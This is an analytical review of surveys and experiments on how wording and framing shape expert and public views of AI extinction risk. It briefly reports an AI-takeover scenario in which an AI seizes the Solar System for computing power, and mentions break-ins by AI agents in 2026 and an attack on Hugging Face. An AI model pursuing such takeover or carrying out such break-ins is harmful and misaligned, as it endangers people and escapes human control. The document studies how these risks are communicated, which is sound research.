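Kruel also asked for the probability of human extinction from "badly done" AI, which he defined as self-modifying general AI that is not provably non-dangerous. Hayes answered zero and called the idea ludicrous. Nilsson said 0.01 per cent during this century, Peter Gacs near 1 per cent, and Loveland "ultimately" 95 per cent.

Loveland believed that humans were safe from an AI takeover this century, and his answer included a gradual replacement of humans by artificial life, so he was not 9,500 times as worried as Nilsson. After Korb pointed out that humans are certain to go extinct eventually, Kruel added "within 100 years" to the question. Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, but thought they might survive if their "robot masters" chose to keep some around. An expert can therefore give a low probability of extinction and still expect a future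 that most people would dread.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees and concludes that most appeared to find extinction implausible. Only 20 gave a full set of dates for AI as good as humans at science and engineering. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10 per cent chance, 2035 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent. Other researchers declined to answer, one because he regarded speculation about AI as a waste of time, so the medians cover only people who were willing to name a year. The medians may also lean towards the views of specialists in general AI, who made up 10 of the 27 interviewees whose predictions were precise enough for MIRI's dataset.

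### Every task or every job

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It keeps the questions almost identical so that it can compare answers over time. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded the definition of the main milestone, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* treats much of their data as not directly comparable.

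In each survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions. It asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table gives the years by which each group's combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent probability.

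| Survey | Respondents to the whole survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, and forecasts for the two milestones should not be so far apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, shows a gap between them far larger than the 13 years by which the "every task" forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. A newspaper could have reported either that experts expected machines to surpass humans within 25 years or that they expected it to take most of a century.

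It is less clear that the two phrases alone caused the gap. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked that group about particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had them name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. The word "occupation" may also remind people of bosses, customers and laws, even when the instructions tell them to ignore adoption. The experiment shows that one set of questions produces later dates than the other, but not which part of that set is responsible.

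### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied how respondents gave their forecasts. It asked some when the chance of reaching a milestone would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and others how likely the milestone was within certain numbers of years. In 2016, the first group's median answer for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 40 years. The second group gave a median probability of 30 per cent that it would arrive within 40 years.

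The difference is larger than it may look. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 30 per cent chance within 40 years means waiting about 78 years for a 50 per cent chance. Other assumptions would change that figure, but the wait would still be longer than 40 years. The two wordings are close to pure equivalence framing, because both ask about the same milestone and a consistent person would give matching answers. AI Impacts combines the two groups in its published forecasts, so a date such as 2047 reflects answers to both wordings.

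Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) randomised the same two formats in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, which asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public when they expected AI systems to have experiences of their own. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median researcher put the chance at 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The median member of the public gave a 25 per cent chance that such systems would never exist. Somebody with that opinion cannot truthfully name a year by which the chance reaches 90 per cent, because it never gets above 75. People who think an event may never happen can easily express this as a probability, but asking them for a year pushes them to answer as if it will happen eventually.

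### Three questions about extinction

In 2022 AI Impacts asked one group of experts for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It asked another group for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. In 2023 it added a third version, which repeated the first question with a 100-year limit.

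| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median in 2022 (respondents) | Median in 2023 (respondents) | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (149) | 5% (about 1,320) | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 10% (162) | 10% (about 660) | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | 5% (about 660) | 14.4% |

The second version describes one way the first could come true, so it cannot be more likely, yet respondents gave it twice the median probability. In 2022 this could have been chance, since the groups were small and contained different people. AI Impacts also suggested the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge a detailed and plausible story more likely than the general category it belongs to. Chance became a less likely explanation when the same thing happened in 2023 with several times as many respondents. The medians exaggerate the effect,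 though, because people tend to answer 5 or 10 per cent, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean was only about a fifth higher for the second version.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) therefore report a range, with 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, giving at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A campaigner could cite this survey to say that half of AI researchers think so, while a critic could cite it to say that most do not.

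This is the most relevant of the randomised comparisons for researchers who hear about unfriendly AI. Naming a mechanism, in this case loss of control, seems to make a disaster more believable than leaving the mechanism open. "Unfriendly AI" names a kind of machine and suggests a mechanism, so it might have a similar effect, but it might also make people picture a hostile robot and laugh.

The 2023 survey also asked respondents to divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If Grace and colleagues had asked only whether AI would turn out well or badly, they would not have learned how many optimists also saw this risk.

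All these answers date from October 2023 or earlier. AI has changed so much since then that the answers are more useful as evidence of how wording affects responses than as forecasts.

### Knowing the vocabulary

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts which safety concepts they knew and how they responded to common arguments. One cluster of experts saw AI as a controllable tool, as Karnofsky had in 2012, while the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent and thought AI safety more important. Of all the experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence". The least concerned experts tended to know the fewest safety concepts.

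Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. That would help if learning the concepts makes people worry. But people who already worry are more likely to read about the subject, and people with worried colleagues may pick up both the concern and the vocabulary from them. AI Impacts could randomly assign its questions, but Field could not randomly assign what his respondents had read over the previous ten years. He therefore found an association between beliefs and vocabulary, and it would be a mistake to report it as an effect of wording.

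Some LessWrong commenters had a similar theory in 2011. One suspected that unconcerned experts did not know about mathematical models of ideal AI such as AIXI, which describes an agent with unlimited computing power, and suggested that Kruel ask them. Hayes replied that he knew this work and did not consider it directly relevant to AI in practice. Uther knew some approximations of AIXI quite well and concluded from them that AI is hard. Kruel himself had read the paper on the drives an advanced AI would have, which other commenters thought the experts did not know about, and found it unconvincing. These are only a few people, but knowing this work had not made them worried.

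Someone can also understand an idea without recognising its name. Ozkural described an AI whose only goal is to learn as much as possible, so it takes over the Solar System to increase its computing power. That is instrumental convergence, but he did not use the term. An experiment could test whether the concept changes minds by explaining it to a random half of a group of researchers and then asking everyone about the risk. Giving the same explanation to some people with the term and to others without it would test whether the label matters.

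### Do alarming messages put researchers off?

Seth Baum argued in *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that alarming messages can alienate AI researchers. He distinguishes extrinsic measures, such as rules and funding, which push researchers to build safer AI whether or not they want to, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to. Rules work better when those who must follow them agree with their purpose. Even a true warning could therefore do harm if it implies that researchers are about to destroy the world, because they may stop listening to people who could help them prevent that. Dai had complained that researchers excuse their work by saying it could never produce a superintelligence, and if Baum is right, accusing them makes that excuse more attractive.

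A commenter on Kruel's second set of email interviews, apparently Paul Christiano, warned that the loaded questions might mainly make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about AI risk. He recommended merging four of the questions into something more neutral. Kruel admitted elsewhere that he was asking partly to get researchers to think about the danger, so their reaction mattered as much as their answers.

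Hayes wrote back about "hysterical dystopian AI futurism", and Bentley found the discussion a little silly. But David Plaisted said he had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that more people were not concerned. Nilsson called LessWrong's goals extremely important. According to Kruel, one professor said that the matter was important and that he would now research it. Hayes and Bentley may well have been dismissive before they opened the email.

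The questions may have done less damage than the response from LessWrong users, who picked the answers apart, often scornfully. One interviewee commented, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot", and another joked about withdrawing permission to publish. A reader asked Kruel to discourage negative comments in future unless they added something new. This supports Baum's general point that researchers respond to how others treat them, although these interviewees were reacting to contempt rather than alarm.

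The AI Impacts surveys offer a rough, larger-scale test of whether alarming messages alienate researchers. The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more priority was about half in 2016, 69 per cent in the summer of 2022 and 70 per cent in October 2023. The call for a pause, Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* and the one-sentence statement about extinction all appeared between the last two surveys, and were probably the most alarming messages AI researchers had ever heard in public. If they had alienated most researchers, support should have fallen. However, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in the same period and might have raised support enough to hide a backlash. An average can also stay the same while some people become more worried and others more hostile.

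The surveys also measure researchers' opinions of safety research, while Baum was concerned with their behavior. A researcher can support more safety research in a survey and still resent the people who say that AI will kill everyone, or refuse to work with them. Nobody seems to have sent randomly chosen researchers either an alarming or a calm message and then checked who changed their work.

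## How messages about AI risk change public opinion

Researchers have tested alarming and reassuring messages about AI on the public. Johanna Roniger came closest to comparing "avoid an unfriendly AI" with "secure a Friendly AI" when she showed frightening and hopeful articles to Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford.

### Fear and hope

Roniger randomly divided 1,200 people into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article dealt only with these dangers, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

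The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Nine per cent of the fear article's readers gave existential risk the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, and its effect would probably have been larger if they had trusted it more.

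All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among people who read the hope article, but the three groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear. People who felt more afraid were also more likely to support regulation. Roniger thinks the hope article did well because readers believed it and came away thinking regulation would work.

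The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. This fits the older arguments about remedies, since someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want them to stop.

However, the hope article described ways to reduce a danger rather than the good things a superintelligence might do, so it was not quite an appeal to secure a Friendly AI. It also contained facts that the fear article left out, and readers may have responded to those facts rather than to the hopeful tone. Roniger wrote only one article of each kind, so some other difference between them might explain the results. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. People who read the fear or hope article were slightly more likely to say they would look for more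 information or talk to somebody about the risks in the next six months, but she didn't check whether they did.

### Articles about benefits and risks

Roniger's articles all described the dangers of AI, but in a larger American experiment, run in May 2024, some participants read only about its benefits. All 3,165 participants began with a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and another read a 405-word article about risks in the same areas of life. For example, the positive article said teaching would be tailored to each student, while the negative one said students might never learn to write well and might spend more time with devices than with teachers.

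On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's ratings of AI's future effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, while the positive article raised them by 0.40. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The positive article did not reduce that support, even though it made people more optimistic about AI's effects. People who read the negative article were more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications.

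Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 points after the negative article and rose by 0.24 after the positive one. The published results list the same two figures for a separate question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a copying error.

How the researchers selected participants might also have affected the results. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article to read. The final control group had 1,330 people, while the article groups had 829 and 877. If the groups started at similar sizes, the rule removed many inattentive people from the article groups only, so those who remained may have differed from the control group before they read anything.

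The articles combined many claims, so nobody can tell which ones changed people's minds. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues had tested single sentences accompanied by pictures. AI development was supported by 58 per cent of people who read no sentence about its effects, 59 per cent of those who read that AI could improve lives, and 55 per cent of those who read that it could bring about the end of humanity. A 400-word article apparently changes opinions much more than a sentence does. "Friendly AI" is only two words long, so its direct effect on somebody who knows nothing else about the subject may well be tiny, but it could have a larger effect on people who use the term for years.

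### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics had complained for years that attention to superintelligence distracted from the harm AI was already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

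Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. They asked participants what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk.

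| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
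| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

If warnings about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only rating that fell was in May, when people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact. That result was on the edge of statistical significance. In June, with more participants, the effect was slightly positive. Judging from its unadjusted p-value, the true effect in June was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points. That range is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in May, but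 it doesn't rule out a small one.

Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both about the same. This is odd, because existential harm would mean the end of humanity, but a ten-point scale may be bad at recording such differences. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried about present risks". The ratings of likelihood and capability support this, but the ratings of impact do not, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely may still worry about it a great deal.

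The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi more cautiously report finding no consistent evidence for it. They tested only part of the claim, since an experiment on the public's concerns can't show how officials will divide their limited time and money.

### Jobs, children and extinction

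A warning that doesn't distract anyone might still be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. The paper is a preprint, and its four authors come from advocacy and campaign organisations. They also want policies that reduce the risk of catastrophe, so they aren't dismissing it.

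In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so they saw each message about three times on average. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

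Trippenbach and colleagues asked respondents to choose between messages, and describe this as a test of which ones would "mobilize" people to do things such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The study didn't measure whether anyone did these things. The scores are also relative, so a campaigner couldn't use them to work out how many more people would act after one message than after another. If 30 per cent of people would sign a petition after a message about jobs, that message would probably beat one about extinction whether the figure for extinction was 28 per cent or 2 per cent. Since there was no control group, the scores also can't show whether any message would make people more likely to act than they already were.

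In their focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs, the most compelling theme, may therefore not produce the most letters to representatives. Children may be a better subject for a campaign, since all three messages about them did well and people of different political views share the concern.

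Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its average a lot. This happened to mental health, where people disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score would have been about zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Different messages about existential risk might also have scored higher, but they would have needed to score much higher to catch up with jobs.

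Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction is an unpopular theme because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think this could make a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" ineffective. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI. Roniger's fear article and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines both raised estimates of existential risk, which would be surprising if people strongly rejected reminders of death.

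A more personal message may not always be better. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, people found stories about AI harming groups more vivid than stories about identifiable individuals, and this difference explained why the stories affected concern differently. The post connects this finding to the "identifiable victim effect", people's tendency to respond more strongly to one person in need than to many, but that tendency would lead to the opposite result.

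Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over present harms will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help against a catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental cause. They acknowledge that politicians might pass only age limits for chatbots. Campaigners who fear extinction might similarly worry that a campaign about jobs would produce only laws about jobs.

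### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave a 13-minute talk. The physicist Greg Kestin then spoke with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

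Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. The median answer, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

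Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times. The median rose by 20 points, but it is the middle person's answer and can jump that far when a few people move from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, which gives a better idea of how much the audience changed.

| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number of people | Estimate rose | Same | Estimate fell | Mean change in percentage points |
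|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The less people knew about the arguments, the more their estimates tended to rise. Kestin and Soares suggest the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answers. Newcomers also had more to learn from an hour's discussion, since people who already knew the arguments had presumably taken them into account beforehand.

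The audience was unusual in that its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction. They began at 50 per cent, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Half of those who came did not complete both surveys. Those who did answered anonymously, but some may still have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who was also one of the study's researchers.

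Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change the Harvard event caused. People may give a different answer simply because they have had an hour to think about the question. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, has the same weakness, because all its participants received the same message between the two sets of questions. A better test at Harvard would have sent a random half of those interested to a talk on another subject.

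### Believing, worrying and acting

The event raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction, and extinction was the least compelling theme in the survey. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers measured different things, and the Harvard audience was also unusual. People who believe that AI might kill everyone may still do nothing because they can't think of anything that would help, while someone who finds extinction absurd might sign a petition to keep chatbots away from children.

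These outcomes can also change independently in the same experiment, as estimates of risk and support for regulation did in Roniger's. People support regulation only if they believe it would work, and an article can make a danger seem greater without making regulation seem more likely to work.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between how close a risk feels and what people want done about it. Participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives, with an AI system suggesting continuations based on details they had provided. The story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 people), and about a cyberattack on satellites in another (894 people). Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same issue or wrote with the AI about something unrelated, such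 as meeting a celebrity.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

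The risk felt closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but support for the policy rose much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. They had also replaced the two questions measuring support with seven sliders that left more room for scores to rise, which may explain part of the difference. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but the results give campaigners a reason not to assume that making a danger feel closer will increase support for action against it. The results are not new evidence for construal level theory, because the experiments didn't measure whether people were thinking abstractly.

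People's concern about AI also depends on whom they are thinking about. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. For their own lives, 36 per cent reported low concern and 35 per cent high concern. Two surveys of "concern" could therefore give different results because one was about society and the other about the respondent.

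Some questions also combine attitudes that people can hold separately. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rate AI on a scale from 1, "always an opportunity" for society, to 7, "always a risk". Somebody who thinks AI could either cure most diseases or kill everyone would probably answer 4, and so would somebody who thinks it will make little difference. A separate question about whether AI requires regulation would help to distinguish these two people, since the second has less reason to want rules. Like this scale, the choice between Friendly and unfriendly AI treats hope and fear as opposites.

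### What the polls show

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to represent the population, it estimated that 9 per cent of the public would mention AI. The estimates were 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons, 37 per cent for pandemics, and 25 per cent for asteroids and other cosmic events.

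When YouGov gave people a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17 per cent picked AI or robots. People in that poll seem to have chosen fewer answers on average, which makes the higher figure for AI more striking. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In either case, seeing AI on a list would make people more likely to choose it.

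Support can look much higher when people only have to agree with a statement. In another YouGov poll, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. At the Harvard event, agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent. The 70 per cent and 9 per cent figures can both be right, since many voters may agree that the danger deserves attention but rarely think about it.

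According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, people may disagree with the statement because they reject its comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, but still want to reduce that risk. The comparison conveys how serious the signatories think the danger is, but it also gives readers another reason to disagree.

Probability estimates are just as easy to misreport. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15 per cent, while the most common answer was about 1 per cent. Either figure could appear in a headline about "the average American", but the two give very different impressions of public opinion.

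These surveys of extinction risk predate the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, but the newest message tests take the break-ins into account. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the attack on Hugging Face, and only then turning to future catastrophes.

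This order follows Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to start with familiar harms, but still includes catastrophe. The attack also gives people a real event to think about before they hear about one that has never happened. Focus groups can show how people react to an argument, but not how many voters it would persuade. To find out whether the order matters, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people the same messages in different orders.

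### One message and years of debate

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message by keeping everything else the same. In public debate, people hear the same message many times, hear others contradict it, and see what AI does in the meantime. An article's effect on opinion may fade within minutes, or appear only after people have encountered the same message many times.

Suppose an article raises a reader's rating of a risk by 0.3 points, and half of the remaining effect wears off each week. After four weeks, about 0.02 points remain. But if the reader sees a similar article every week, the increase builds to about 0.6 points just after each article, twice what a researcher would measure after the first one. These numbers are invented, and repetition might just as well bore people. To find out whether the effects build up, researchers would need to question the same people again after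 weeks or months.

By the time of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments in February 2024, even the control groups had lived through a year of news about extinction from AI, including the 2023 statement. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines. If the earlier news had already made the public less concerned about biased algorithms, all the groups would have started out less concerned, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

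People also learn about AI from friends, politicians and their own use of chatbots. A voter may ignore an article about AI and then take its argument seriously when a colleague repeats it. Once parties take opposing positions, voters may judge a message by who supports it. An experiment with an anonymous article leaves out all these influences.

Online search data cover a longer period, although they measure interest rather than opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues studied worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement appeared but remained rare, and the Bletchley Park summit that autumn made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose alongside searches about AI and suicide. News outlets were then covering the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California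 whose family had sued over it.

The timing suggests that one family's loss got more people interested in regulation than two years of warnings about extinction had. But those warnings may have made journalists more likely to cover the story and readers more likely to connect it with regulation. People searching for "AI regulation" may also have wanted to know what the law was rather than change it.
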